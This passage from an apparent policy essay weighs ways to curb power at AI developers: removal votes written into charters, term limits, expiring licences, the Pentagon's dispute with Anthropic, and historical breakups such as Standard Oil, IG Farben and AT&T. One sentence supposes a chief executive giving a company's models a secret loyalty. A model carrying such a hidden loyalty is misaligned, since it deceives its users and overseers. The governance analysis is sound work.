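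Bans on serving as a company director apply across industries. British courts can disqualify an unfit director for up to 15 years, usually after a company has failed but sometimes after a breach of competition law, and violating the ban is a crime. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can ask a court to bar someone who has committed securities fraud. The SEC charged Musk in 2018 over a tweet about taking his car company, Tesla, private. Levine and colleagues recall in their letter that Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million and that he had to give up the chairmanship for at least three years. He continued to run the company as chief executive.

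All these powers require wrongdoing, so unlike ostracism they don't cover someone who has simply become too powerful.

### The ban on bills of attainder

Congress could not fill that gap by passing a law dismissing a particular chief executive. The US Constitution forbids Congress and the states from passing bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named or easily identified person without a trial.

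Losing a job can count as punishment. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the pay of three named federal employees whom members of Congress had accused of subversion. In *United States v. Brown* (1965), it struck down a law that made it a crime for members of the Communist Party to hold office in a trade union.

A law can sometimes single out a company if its purpose is to protect the public. In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld Congress's ban on government use of software from the Russian company Kaspersky Lab, because it saw the ban as a way to protect federal computers rather than punish the company. A statute dismissing Altman or Musk by name would almost certainly fail. A statute that set conditions for running any developer above a compute threshold would have a much better chance, though courts would be suspicious of a threshold that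 fitted only one person.

The ban applies mainly to legislatures. When officials act against a company under a general law, other limits apply, such as the rights to fair procedure and free speech. A dispute in 2026 tested how well those limits protect an AI developer.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic later wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. After talks failed, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their Pentagon work.

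The Pentagon relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see continued use of Claude in its systems as a national security risk (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal. CCIA, a trade group, objected that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

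Like ostracism, the label excluded its target without a criminal charge, but citizens did not vote on it. The department that had failed to get the contract terms it wanted also chose the penalty, and judges could review the decision only afterwards. A military customer has good reasons to be free to choose its suppliers, but the label also affected what other companies could use, which ending a contract would not have done.

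It did little to reduce Anthropic's power. The contract was worth slightly more than one day of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Anthropic completed its record flotation two months after the appeals court's ruling. The effect on other developers could be larger. A company that depends more on government work might drop its own limits on military use to avoid the same treatment, which would remove one check on how officials use AI.

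### Writing a vote into a charter or licence

Ostracism's scheduled vote, which needs no accusation, and its mild penalty, which the voters can reverse, could both work in an AI company. A charter could have an independent panel decide every year whether to hold a vote on the chief executive. If the panel called a vote, it would take place two months later. A chief executive who lost would step aside for two years, keeping all shares and income but giving up the shares' voting rights, access to the company's systems and any say in its decisions.

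Holding removal votes on a fixed calendar would avoid some of the trouble that followed OpenAI's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023. Staff, lenders and customers would know that a removal was possible, and the company would have to keep a successor ready. Because a vote to remove would not imply misconduct, the panel could act on a worry that it couldn't prove. A mistaken removal would also do less harm than a mistaken lifetime ban.

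A rule for removing the head of an AI company by vote is simplest to put in the company's own charter, because constitutional limits on punishment and procedure apply to governments, not companies. A government could instead make the vote a licence condition for every developer above a certain size, but US courts would probably then insist on reasons and a hearing. That would make the process fairer, but slower and more like a trial.

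OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trustees might adopt such a rule, since it would give them more power. Musk and Zuckerberg can already get what they want without one, so they have no reason to adopt it voluntarily. They would be most likely to agree when their companies needed a licence or a large government contract. The pension investors' failure at SpaceX suggests that a request from shareholders won't be enough.

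The vote would be most useful if the danger came from one person, such as a chief executive who planned to give the company's models a secret loyalty. It would achieve much less if the danger came from the company's assets. Any successor to Altman would have inherited them, along with the same investors and pressure to stay ahead of rivals.

A reversible penalty also gives staff and investors a reason to fight for the leader's return. The charter could allow only the original voters to shorten an exile, and contracts could bar the company's main compute suppliers from hiring the exiled leader in the meantime. These rules would have made Altman's return harder, but they couldn't have forced hundreds of employees to stay. Voters who ignore employees who might quit risk the same result, but giving those employees the deciding vote would usually protect a popular founder.

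Rivals and officials would try to use the vote too. If an annual public vote removed the one person in the whole industry with the most votes against them, two large developers could combine their influence against a third, as Nicias and Alcibiades supposedly did against Hyperbolus. A separate yes-or-no vote on each chief executive would remove that incentive. The government should not decide when votes are held or choose the panel, since the Pentagon dispute shows how quickly an official can come to see a company's refusal as a threat.

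## Limiting time in power

Rivals and officials have fewer chances to abuse a term limit than a removal vote, because the end date is set before anyone knows who will hold the power or how they will use it. But the holder also knows the date and has years to prepare for it.

### The choices behind an end date

Anyone who writes a term limit has to decide how long the term lasts, whether the holder can serve another, whether the limit ends one person's tenure or the power itself, and who has to act on the last day.

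| Power | Length | Could the holder repeat it? | What ended | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman consul | 1 year | After ten years, under a law of 342 BC | One person's tenure | Voters, by electing successors |
| Roman dictator | Up to 6 months | Only with a new appointment | The emergency office | The dictator, by resigning |
| US president | 4 years | Once | One person's tenure | Voters and officials, by installing a successor |
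| Second Bank of the United States | 20 years | Only with a new law | The company's federal charter | Congress and the president, to keep it alive |

A short term limits the damage a bad officeholder can do, but leaves little time to learn the job. For companies, the most important choice is whether the limit replaces the holder or ends the power itself. The presidency passes intact to somebody else when a president leaves, but a company whose charter expires loses its power unless a legislature renews the charter. Its supporters therefore have to win a vote that its opponents only have to block.

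### Rome's six-month dictators

The Romans elected two consuls a year to lead the state and command its armies, and each could block the other. In an emergency, a consul could name a dictator who outranked everyone for up to six months. Cincinnatus, the most admired dictator, took office in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis and resigned within sixteen days. The Romans appointed dictators dozens of times before 202 BC, and as far as we know, no dictator in that period kept the office by force.

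Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, treats the Roman dictatorship as the closest historical precedent for a powerful AI system that accepts correction. Rost argues that it worked because the dictator was not vastly more capable than the people who had to check him, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered for refusing. The dictator's soldiers were also citizens with farms to go back to.

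The limit on consuls weakened first. With Germanic tribes threatening Italy, voters ignored the required ten-year gap between terms and elected the general Marius consul for five years in a row, from 104 to 100 BC. By then many soldiers were poor men who relied on their general for land after the war. In 82 BC Sulla, who had captured Rome with such an army, revived the dictatorship without an end date. He killed his opponents, restored the ten-year rule for consuls, and then gave up power voluntarily. Julius Caesar instead took longer and longer terms as dictator. He held the office for eleven days in 49 BC, was appointed for a longer period the next year and for ten years in 46 BC, and became dictator for life in early 44 BC, shortly before a group of senators killed him.

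The six-month rule had always depended on the dictator's soldiers going home. Rost cites a related criticism of emergency powers modelled on Rome's, that they provide stronger means of handing over power than of getting it back.

### How presidents stay on

American presidents followed George Washington's example and served at most two terms until Franklin Roosevelt won four elections between 1932 and 1944. The Twenty-second Amendment, ratified in 1951, turned this custom into law. Nobody can be elected president more than twice, and anyone who has served more than two years of another president's term can be elected only once.

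The Twenty-Second Amendment bars anyone from being *elected* president more than twice, which may leave a loophole. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) describes a law professor's argument that a president who alternated with the vice-president could hold power for up to sixteen years. The Twelfth Amendment bars anyone ineligible for the presidency from the vice-presidency, but lawyers disagree about whether someone who can't be *elected* president is ineligible to *be* president. *The Twice and Future President* (Mulholland, 2025) discussed these loopholes after the Trump Organization released "Trump 2028" merchandise and Donald Trump suggested that he was open to a third term.

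Versteeg and colleagues looked at every case they could find from 2000 to August 2018 in which a president's final term was due to end. They counted 234 cases in 106 countries and found 60 attempts to get round the limit, of which 40 succeeded.

| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Persuade a court to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
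| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

None of these leaders ignored the constitution outright. A breach of a two-term limit is easy to see, so a president who overstays without a legal excuse gives opponents an obvious reason to protest. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to the legislature and the amendments failed. Courts were much less help. Only Colombia's stopped an attempt, and courts contributed to about 30% of the successful attempts to overstay. The record has hardly improved since then. China's Xi Jinping began a third term in 2023, and El Salvador's legislature abolished presidential term limits in 2025.

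Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that would-be authoritarians are more likely to obey a rule that makes them leave office for a while than one that bars them for good, and that rivals can grow stronger in the meantime. The risk is that a leader keeps control from another post, as Vladimir Putin did in Russia. He obeyed a ban on more than two consecutive terms by making Dmitry Medvedev president in 2008, kept control as prime minister, and returned to the presidency in 2012.

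Who can extend a term limit also matters. New York City voters limited city officials to two terms in 1993 and in 1996 refused to allow a third. In 2008 the city council voted 29 to 22 to allow a third term, which let Mayor Michael Bloomberg run again. Voters restored the two-term limit in 2010 by three to one, but *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Niemi and Rulison, 2011) points out that the ballot gave them no way to apply it to officials already in office.

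### What a final term does to behaviour

A politician who can't run again has less reason to please voters. Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, tested this by comparing US governors from 1950 to 1986 who faced a binding limit with those who could run again. Taxes and spending responded to the limit when the governor was a Democrat. They also linked binding limits to lower state income. But when they later added data up to the mid-1990s, the effect had faded, and they couldn't explain why.

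Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, found a likely reason. In the early post-war years, most term-limited governors could serve only one term. Many states then raised the limit to two, so more final-term governors had already won re-election, and voters had voted out some of the weaker ones. In the fourteen states that made this change, Alt and colleagues compared two kinds of governor with first-term governors who could not run again.

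| Outcome | First term, can run again | Second term, cannot run again |
|---|---|---|
| State spending per person | About 5% lower | About 4% lower |
| State taxes per person | About 4% lower | About 3% lower |
| State's borrowing cost | 0.06 percentage points lower | 0.07 points lower |
| Economic growth | 0.7 points higher | 0.5 points higher (less certain) |

The middle column measures the effect of facing another election, and the last column measures the effect of competence, whether from selection or experience. The two effects are about the same size, which is why the apparent harm from term limits shrank as second terms became common. Treating low taxes and spending as good performance is a judgement that people who value public services may not share.

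A simplified version of the model Alt and colleagues use shows how the effects combine. Suppose half of all candidates are competent. A competent governor who works hard always succeeds, one who coasts succeeds 60% of the time, and an incompetent one always fails. Voters re-elect only governors who succeed.

- With a one-term limit nobody works hard, and the success rate is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%.
- With a two-term limit, competent first-term governors work hard to win again, so 50% succeed. Every second-term governor is competent but coasts, so 60% succeed.
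- With no limit, second-term governors are competent and still work hard, so all of them succeed.

Under these assumptions, a limit only does harm. But the model assumes that voters can always remove a governor who fails, and long tenure can make that harder. Smart and Sturm give another argument for limits in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability*. A limit makes office less valuable, so politicians have less reason to hide what they want, and voters can more easily spot the ones they disagree with. In their model, a two-term limit can leave voters better off.

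The best-known evidence on corruption comes from Brazil, where mayors can serve two consecutive terms and the federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery for audits in 2003. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2009) found that first-term mayors misappropriated 27% less of their federal money than second-term mayors, a difference of about $55,000 for the average municipality. The difference persisted in a comparison of municipalities where the sitting mayor had barely won or barely lost. But first-term and second-term mayors hardly differed where there were local media or public prosecutors.

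Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025), in *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, repeated the test with far more data, using the language model GPT-4 to classify 2,197 audit reports from 2003 to 2015. Auditors were 4.7 percentage points less likely to find corruption under first-term mayors. The differences in the number of cases and the share of money affected were smaller than in the original study and not statistically significant. The effect was strong in 2003–04, almost disappeared from 2005 to 2012, and came back from 2013. Dahis and colleagues suspect that the courts explain part of this, because mayors elected in 2004 and 2008 were more likely to face prosecution than those elected before or after, and a real threat of punishment seems to restrain people who no longer need votes.

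### When the overseers rotate

Twenty-one American states adopted term limits for their legislators in the early 1990s. Courts later struck down some of these limits and legislators repealed others, and *Out with the Old, In with the Republicans* (2025) counts sixteen states with limits today. Supporters hoped to replace career politicians with ordinary citizens, but Niemi and Rulison find little sign that this happened. Most newcomers also wanted political careers and looked for another office when their time ran out.

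The limits did move power elsewhere. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Carey, Niemi and colleagues, 2006) concluded that governors and civil servants gained influence while party leaders and committee chairs lost it. Its evidence is a 2002 survey of legislators in all fifty states, so it measures what politicians thought had happened. Budget changes are consistent with that conclusion. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Report Chronicles Downside of Term Limits* (2006) describes four case studies in which legislators made far fewer changes to governors' budgets once limits took effect. *Term Limits in State Legislatures*, an earlier book by Carey, Niemi and Powell, suggested that legislative staff might have gained influence as well.

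The effect of term limits on lobbyists' influence is harder to judge. Inexperienced legislators need more information from lobbyists, but lobbyists lose useful friends when veterans leave. Strickland and Crosson (2022), in *K Street on main*, studied lobbying contracts across the American states over 28 years and found that term limits were associated with less lobbying by people who represent several clients at once. These lobbyists depend most on personal connections and tend to charge more, so the limits may have weakened the best-connected lobbyists even as legislators became more dependent on lobbyists in general.

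If an AI regulator's commissioners left every four years while a developer's lawyers and engineers stayed, the developer would soon know more about the rules than the people enforcing them. Long, overlapping terms for commissioners would help, as would a permanent technical staff.

### Charters that expired

In 1791 Congress chartered the Bank of the United States for twenty years. It held the government's money, lent to the Treasury, and restrained state banks by presenting their notes for payment in gold and silver. Its supporters tried to renew the charter in 1811, but the House of Representatives shelved the bill by 65 votes to 64, and the vice-president broke a tie in the Senate by voting against it.

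The bank wound up its business, and state banks multiplied. War with Britain began in 1812, and the Treasury struggled to borrow and to move money around the country. Most banks outside New England stopped exchanging their notes for coin in 1814. Two years later, President James Madison, who had opposed the first bank as unconstitutional, signed a twenty-year charter for a second.

The Second Bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, asked Congress to renew the bank's charter in 1832, four years early, hoping that President Andrew Jackson wouldn't dare to refuse in an election year. Congress passed the bill, Jackson vetoed it, and voters re-elected him. Jackson then moved the government's deposits into state banks, dismissing a Treasury secretary who refused to do it. Biddle called in loans, partly to cause enough distress to change minds in Congress. Businesses failed, but the episode made many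 people more certain that no private company should have so much power. When the federal charter ended in 1836, Biddle's bank continued under a Pennsylvania charter until it collapsed in 1841.

Economic historians still argue about how much harm the end of the Second Bank did. On the traditional account, state banks lent recklessly without the Bank to restrain them, causing the inflation of the mid-1830s and the financial panic of 1837. In 1969 the economist Peter Temin argued that the banks had maintained their reserves, that inflows of silver had expanded the money supply, and that tighter credit in Britain had helped to end the boom. Peter Rousseau later attributed more of the panic to federal policy, because transfers of federal money between states and a rule that buyers of public land pay in coin had drained the reserves of New York's banks. If Rousseau is right, much of the damage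 came from how officials handled federal money after the Bank lost its role, and they could have handled it differently without renewing the charter.

Britain's East India Company shows how much power a company can gain when a legislature keeps renewing its charter. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 for fifteen years of trade. Two centuries later it ruled much of India and had an army of around 200,000 men.

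| Year | What Parliament decided |
|---|---|
| 1793 | Renewed the charter for twenty years, with a small allowance for private traders |
| 1813 | Renewed it for twenty years, but ended the monopoly on trade with India except in tea |
| 1833 | Renewed it for twenty years, but ended the China monopoly and the company's commercial business |
| 1853 | Let it keep governing India, with no fixed end date |
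| 1858 | Transferred its rule over India to the Crown after the rebellion of 1857 |

Each time the East India Company's charter came up for renewal, the deadline forced an inquiry and gave rival merchants a chance to demand a share of the trade. Over successive renewals, Parliament removed the company's commercial privileges one at a time. It let the company keep its most dangerous power, governing millions of people, until a war showed how badly the company was using it. By then the company was running courts, taxes and an army, and Parliament had nothing ready to replace it.

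### Rotating the auditors

An auditor that works for the same company for decades may become too friendly with it. European Union rules therefore require banks, insurers and listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, though national governments can extend this to twenty if the company puts the contract out to tender. The United States requires the lead audit partner to rotate after five years but lets the firm stay.

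The evidence for making companies change audit firms is weak. Italy has required it since the 1970s, and Mara Cameran and colleagues found that departing Italian auditors charged about 7% more than normal in their last year. New ones charged about 16% less in their first year, then raised their fees by enough to cancel the saving. Accounts were of lower quality in the first three years after a change than later, presumably because the new firm was still learning the business. In a 2003 study, the US General Accounting Office estimated that forced rotation would add 43% to 128% to audit-related costs in the first year. That estimate drew on surveys of audit firms and their clients, who mostly disliked the idea.

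The food company Parmalat got around the Italian rule. It changed its main auditor in 1999 as the law required, but the old firm kept auditing some of its subsidiaries. One of these, in the Cayman Islands, claimed to have nearly €4 billion in a bank account that didn't exist. Parmalat collapsed in 2003.

The same questions will come up when Illinois's audits of frontier developers begin. Very few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, so forced rotation could replace a good evaluator with a poor one. A better rule might keep the organisation, rotate the people who lead the work, and give a second organisation access every few years to check the results.

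### A limit on years at the top

An eight-year limit on leading a frontier developer would already have ended Elon Musk's leadership of SpaceX, which began in 2002, and Mark Zuckerberg's of Meta, which began in 2004. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI since 2019, would reach the limit in 2027, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei in 2029. The rule would need careful wording, because a limit on unbroken service might have restarted Altman's count when he returned from his four-day dismissal.

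The research on governors suggests that a term limit does the most harm where the holder can lose the job. A chief executive who answers to an independent board has a reason to perform well, and a final term weakens it. Musk and Zuckerberg control the votes that could remove them, so they have much less of this incentive to begin with. A limit would also set an end date for either of them, which their other shareholders can't do.

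Founders who control their companies' votes could get around a term limit on chief executives by appointing a placeholder. When presidents tried this, four out of six failed, in part because a new president has an office and supporters of his own. A new chief executive of Meta would still answer to Zuckerberg, because he controls the shareholder vote. A time limit on founders' extra votes would do more to limit their power. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large American pension funds, wants companies with extra-vote shares to convert them to ordinary shares within seven years of joining the stock market. Under that rule, Zuckerberg would have lost control of Meta in 2019 unless other shareholders had chosen to keep him.

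A leader near the end of their term may also take more risk. In 1991 Patricia Dechow and Richard Sloan found that chief executives tended to spend less on research and development in their final years, since the benefits would come after they left. Safety research has the same drawback for a departing head of an AI company, who might also rush out a dangerous model to secure a place in history. A company could counter this by requiring departing leaders to hold their shares for several years and to repay bonuses if serious problems emerge.

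Even a well-drafted term limit does little to reduce the company's power, which passes intact to the successor. To end that power on a set date, a government would have to license the company.

### A licence that lapses

State AI laws in California, New York and Illinois require disclosure but not a licence, so a legislature would have to create one. Suppose it required every developer that trains models above a compute threshold to hold a two-year licence. The licence would cover training new models and running finished ones for customers, and an independent commission would decide whether to renew it.

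1. A year before the licence expires, the developer applies to renew it. It discloses its unreleased models, safety incidents and compute contracts, and outside evaluators begin testing.
2. Six months before expiry, the commission publishes its findings, leaving out dangerous details. The developer, its staff, its critics and its customers respond. Hospitals, banks and government departments that depend on the developer have to show that they can switch to another supplier.
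3. Three months before expiry, the commissioners vote. Permission to train lapses unless a majority renews it. Permission to serve existing customers continues for another year whatever the result.
4. If the commission has refused, training stops on the expiry date. Cloud companies cut the developer's compute to what it needs for its customers, and inspectors check their records.
5. Over the next year, customers move to other suppliers and the cloud companies rent the spare chips to whoever takes those customers on. An administrator keeps the weights secure and pays the staff who guard them.
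6. At the end of that year the developer shuts its models down. It can apply for a new licence later, which gives it a reason to cooperate.

The most important detail is whether permission to train lapses if the commission does nothing. Under US administrative law, a licence for a continuing activity normally stays in force while the agency considers a timely renewal application. The Indian Point nuclear plant near New York ran this way for years after its reactors' licences were due to expire in 2013 and 2015. A developer with good lawyers could do the same unless the statute clearly said that permission would lapse.

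Customers would also need another provider. On Epoch AI's estimates, serving OpenAI's users at the end of 2025 would have taken about a fifth of the other four frontier developers' combined compute. Those developers could hardly have spared that much overnight, but OpenAI rents most of its chips, so the cloud companies could have reassigned them to the developers taking on its customers.

A developer will take the threat of refusal seriously only if the commission would be better off carrying it out. Put simply, the commission should refuse when

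*pL* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that renewal leads to serious harm, *L* is the cost of that harm, and *C* is the cost of refusing. Suppose the harm would cost $1 trillion. If closing the developer completely would cost its customers $100 billion, refusal makes sense only when the chance of harm is above 10%. If stopping only its training would cost $10 billion, a 1% chance is enough. The commission's most believable threat is therefore to stop training and leave customers alone, at least at first. It should also not depend on licence fees for its budget, or each refusal would cost it money.

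### How a developer could outlast its licence

The commission's position would get weaker with every renewal. A developer facing a renewal decision in two years would have good reason to sign up hospitals, schools and ministries, since each one raises *C*. Its suppliers would also lobby for it. Parliament was in a similar position with the East India Company, and for decades it removed only the privileges that were easiest to take away.

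A developer refused a licence could also find another way to keep operating, as Biddle did when he found another charter. It might move its training abroad, or sell its weights and send its researchers to a company that still had a licence. The statute would have to treat such a buyer as the same developer. Moving abroad would be harder while most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, but a foreign government that wanted its own frontier developer might offer a great deal of help.

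The last months before a renewal decision would be the most dangerous. A developer that expected a refusal might start its largest training run before the decision. It might also publish its weights to win public sympathy or make the refusal pointless. The commission would need the power to ban the publication of weights and cap new training runs from the day the developer applied for renewal. A cap would also slow safe developers, so it should be higher for those with a good record.

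The length of the licence is also a problem, because the compute needed for a given capability would fall during the term. The table shows by how much, at the yearly rates of improvement that researchers have estimated.

| Length of licence | 3× a year | 6× a year | 9× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7-fold | 2.4-fold | 3-fold |
| 1 year | 3-fold | 6-fold | 9-fold |
| 2 years | 9-fold | 36-fold | 81-fold |
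| 4 years | 81-fold | About 1,300-fold | About 6,600-fold |

By the end of a four-year licence, the commission's original assessment would be of very little use in judging the models the developer was training. Shorter licences would require much more work. At the pace of METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic, a single team would need more than a year to cover five developers, and a full renewal would involve many more questions than that assessment did. Investors would also hesitate to pay for a data centre that the developer might not be allowed to use in six months.

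The commission could instead license an amount of training compute. A developer would need renewal once it had used its allowance, so one that trained faster would face review sooner, and the commission would not spend time reviewing a company that had hardly trained anything. As with any compute threshold, the commission would still have to cut the allowance regularly, by five-sixths a year if efficiency improved sixfold each year.

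## What company breakups achieved and cost

Licensing AI developers would require a new law, but American courts can already break up a company that gained or kept a monopoly illegally, under the Sherman Act of 1890. They have rarely broken up large companies, and the results are mixed. Invention in telecommunications seems to have increased after AT&T's breakup in 1984, but after Standard Oil's in 1911, oil prices rose and John D. Rockefeller's fortune tripled. In 2025 and 2026, American judges refused to break up Google twice and Meta once.

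### From lawsuit to separation

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states can all bring monopoly cases. A breakup normally takes six steps:

1. The government defines a market and proves that the company has monopoly power in it, meaning the power to raise prices or shut out competitors. The usual evidence is a large market share that newcomers can't easily reduce.
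2. It proves that the company gained or kept this power by unlawful conduct, such as exclusive contracts that block rivals, and not just by offering a better product.
3. The judge holds a separate hearing to choose a remedy.
4. If the remedy is a breakup, the judge decides where to divide the company.
5. The company splits its assets, staff, contracts and patents. It then gives its shareholders shares in each successor or sells one part to a buyer.
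6. The court supervises the result, often for years. It may forbid the successors to merge again, or make them supply each other until each can operate alone.

The Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Post-Trial Brief* (2025), filed in its suit over Google's advertising business, lists four aims that Supreme Court rulings set for the remedy in a monopoly case. The remedy should stop the unlawful conduct, end the monopoly, take away what the company gained by breaking the law, and prevent practices that could create a new monopoly.

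Dividing the assets can cause many small disputes. In the same case, the Department of Justice proposed that the buyer of Google's advertising exchange should get its customer contracts, records, ad-targeting data and anything else reasonably necessary to run the exchange. An independent trustee would have decided what was necessary.

### Why the dividing line matters

A breakup can raise prices if the court divides the company in the wrong place. Suppose a product has two parts that are useless separately, such as an operating system and the programs that run on it. The product costs nothing to make, and customers buy 100 − *P* units at a price of *P* for the whole product. A monopolist earns *P*(100 − *P*), which is highest when *P* is 50.

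| After the breakup | What customers pay | Units sold |
|---|---|---|
| No breakup: one company sells the whole product | 50 | 50 |
| Two rivals each sell the whole product | 33 | 67 |
| Two companies each sell one of the two parts | 67 | 33 |

The middle row assumes that each rival chooses how much to sell, taking the other's sales as given. In the last row, one company charges *p* and the other *q*. The first earns *p*(100 − *p* − *q*), so its best price is (100 − *q*)/2. The same reasoning applies to the second, so both charge about 33. Customers pay a third more in total than they paid the monopolist, because each company ignores the sales the other loses when it raises its own price. The French economist Augustin Cournot described this problem in 1838.

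Governments still sometimes separate complementary businesses, because a company that owns both parts can use one to keep rivals out of the other. In this example, if competition after the separation drove the price of one part to zero, the owner of the other would charge 50. Customers would pay the same total as before the separation, and would gain only when that part faced competition too.

### Standard Oil and Rockefeller's fortune

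Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil in the 1880s. It ran efficient refineries, but it also extracted secret discounts from railways, bought out rivals and cut prices wherever a new competitor appeared. The government sued in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court gave the company six months to dissolve.

Standard Oil was a holding company that controlled its subsidiaries by owning their shares, so the separation was simple and did not require dividing any refineries. It gave the shares of 33 subsidiaries to its own shareholders and carried on as a smaller company. But the same people now owned all 34 companies, and most of these kept to their old territories, where they had little reason to compete with each other.

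The average price of American crude oil rose after the breakup, from 61 cents a barrel in 1911 to 95 cents in 1913. The number of motor vehicles in the country roughly doubled over those two years, so growing demand probably explains much of the increase. Standard had also been the largest buyer of crude, and competition among several buyers would tend to raise the price producers received. The rise is therefore only weak evidence that the breakup failed.

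Rockefeller owned about a quarter of Standard Oil and received the same share of each successor company. Investors soon valued the parts much more highly than the whole. Ron Chernow's biography *Titan* (1998) puts Rockefeller's fortune at about $300 million in 1911 and $900 million in 1913. A breakup that gives shareholders a stake in every part leaves them at least as rich as before.

Competition had begun to return before the court broke up Standard Oil. New oil fields and companies such as Gulf and Texaco had helped reduce Standard's share of refining to about 65% by 1911. The breakup may have done more for invention. William Burton, a chemist at Standard Oil of Indiana, had found a way to get far more petrol from each barrel of oil by heating it under pressure. Daniel Yergin recounts in *The Prize* (1990) that the parent company's directors thought the process too dangerous to fund. After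 the breakup, the Indiana company built the equipment itself and licensed the process to others. This case shows that a single head office can block a good idea, but not how often that happened.

### IG Farben after the war

Six German chemical companies, including BASF, Bayer and Hoechst, merged in 1925 to form IG Farben. During the Second World War it made synthetic fuel and rubber for the German war effort, used prisoners from Auschwitz as forced labour, and part-owned the company that supplied poison gas to the death camps. The Allies seized it in 1945, mainly to punish the company and stop Germany from rearming rather than to lower the price of dyes.

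American officials at first hoped to split IG Farben into dozens of companies. As the Cold War developed, Western governments wanted a strong West German economy and settled for a few large companies. BASF, Bayer and Hoechst became independent again in 1952, together with several smaller firms. The split largely followed the occupation zones, since BASF's main plant was in the French zone, Bayer's in the British and Hoechst's in the American. The Soviet authorities took the plants in the east.

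In *Competition and Innovation: The Breakup of IG Farben* (2022), the economist Felix Poege compared technologies in which the breakup reduced concentration with others in which it made less difference. Patenting rose strongly where concentration fell, mostly because of German companies that had never belonged to IG Farben. The patents' wording suggested that companies were not simply patenting more of what they already did.

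This is unusually good evidence about cause, because the Allies' choice of IG Farben did not depend on how inventive its markets were about to become. In a normal competition case, the government may sue just as new technology is opening the market anyway. But much else changed in Germany after 1945. Chemical companies lost plants and foreign patents, and later switched from coal to oil as their main raw material. Poege's comparison removes the effects of changes that influenced all technologies equally, but not of changes that happened to favour technologies where concentration fell.

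The breakup did less to keep IG Farben's leaders from power. Fritz ter Meer, a director convicted of war crimes at Nuremberg, became chairman of Bayer's supervisory board in 1956.

### AT&T's patents and its breakup

AT&T owned most of America's local telephone companies, the main long-distance network, the equipment maker Western Electric and the research centre Bell Labs. Its local companies bought nearly all their equipment from Western Electric, which left other manufacturers with few customers. The government sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Defense Department, which relied on AT&T for military research, lobbied against a breakup.

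In 1956 the government and AT&T agreed on a decree that did not break up the company. AT&T had to license all of its roughly 7,800 existing patents royalty-free and stay out of most businesses other than telephone service. The patents covered the transistor, among other inventions, and more than half were mainly useful outside telecommunications.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how much other companies built on these AT&T patents. They matched each patent with others from the same year and technology field that had been cited about as often before the lawsuit. In the first five years after the decree, other companies cited AT&T's patents about 17% more than expected from the matched patents. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

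Citations to AT&T's patents increased only outside telecommunications. A company that used a free AT&T patent to build a better telephone switch still couldn't sell it to AT&T's local companies. Access to technology seems to have helped only where inventors also had access to customers. The decree also kept AT&T out of most other industries, so some of the increase may have come from inventors' confidence that AT&T would not compete with them. Citations count how often inventors build on an idea but don't measure how much the results are worth.

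The government sued again in 1974, arguing that AT&T used its local monopolies to shut out rivals in long-distance service and equipment. The company agreed to a breakup in 1982, during the trial, and carried it out on 1 January 1984. AT&T kept long-distance service, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs. Its 22 local companies became seven regional ones, known as the Baby Bells. The settlement required AT&T to give them enough facilities, staff and technical information to run local service without it. The breakup separated the local monopolies from the businesses that could face competition, so the Baby Bells remained monopolies and regulators continued to set their prices.

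AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to 55% ten years later, and calls became much cheaper. Regulators caused much of the price drop by cutting the fees that long-distance companies paid to use local networks and moving more of the cost onto local customers' bills.

*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that telecommunications patents by American inventors increased by about 19% after the breakup. The increase came from companies outside the old Bell system. AT&T's successors patented less than before but produced as many of the most important inventions. This partly eases the worry that the breakup would harm Bell Labs, whose expensive basic research had depended on monopoly profits.

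The estimate depends on guessing how many telecommunications patents there would have been without the breakup. Fibre-optic cables, digital switches, mobile phones and computer networks all spread during the same period and would have attracted inventors anyway. It is more plausible that the breakup helped outsiders sell their inventions, because the Baby Bells no longer had a reason to buy from Western Electric. The 1956 decree had failed to help outsiders in this way.

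Supervision was slow. For more than a decade, Judge Harold Greene decided what the Baby Bells could sell, and they asked him for hundreds of exemptions. Congress ended the arrangement in 1996 and opened local service to competition. By the end of 2006, mergers had combined six of the seven Baby Bells into two companies, one of which had bought AT&T and taken its name.

### The Microsoft breakup that never happened

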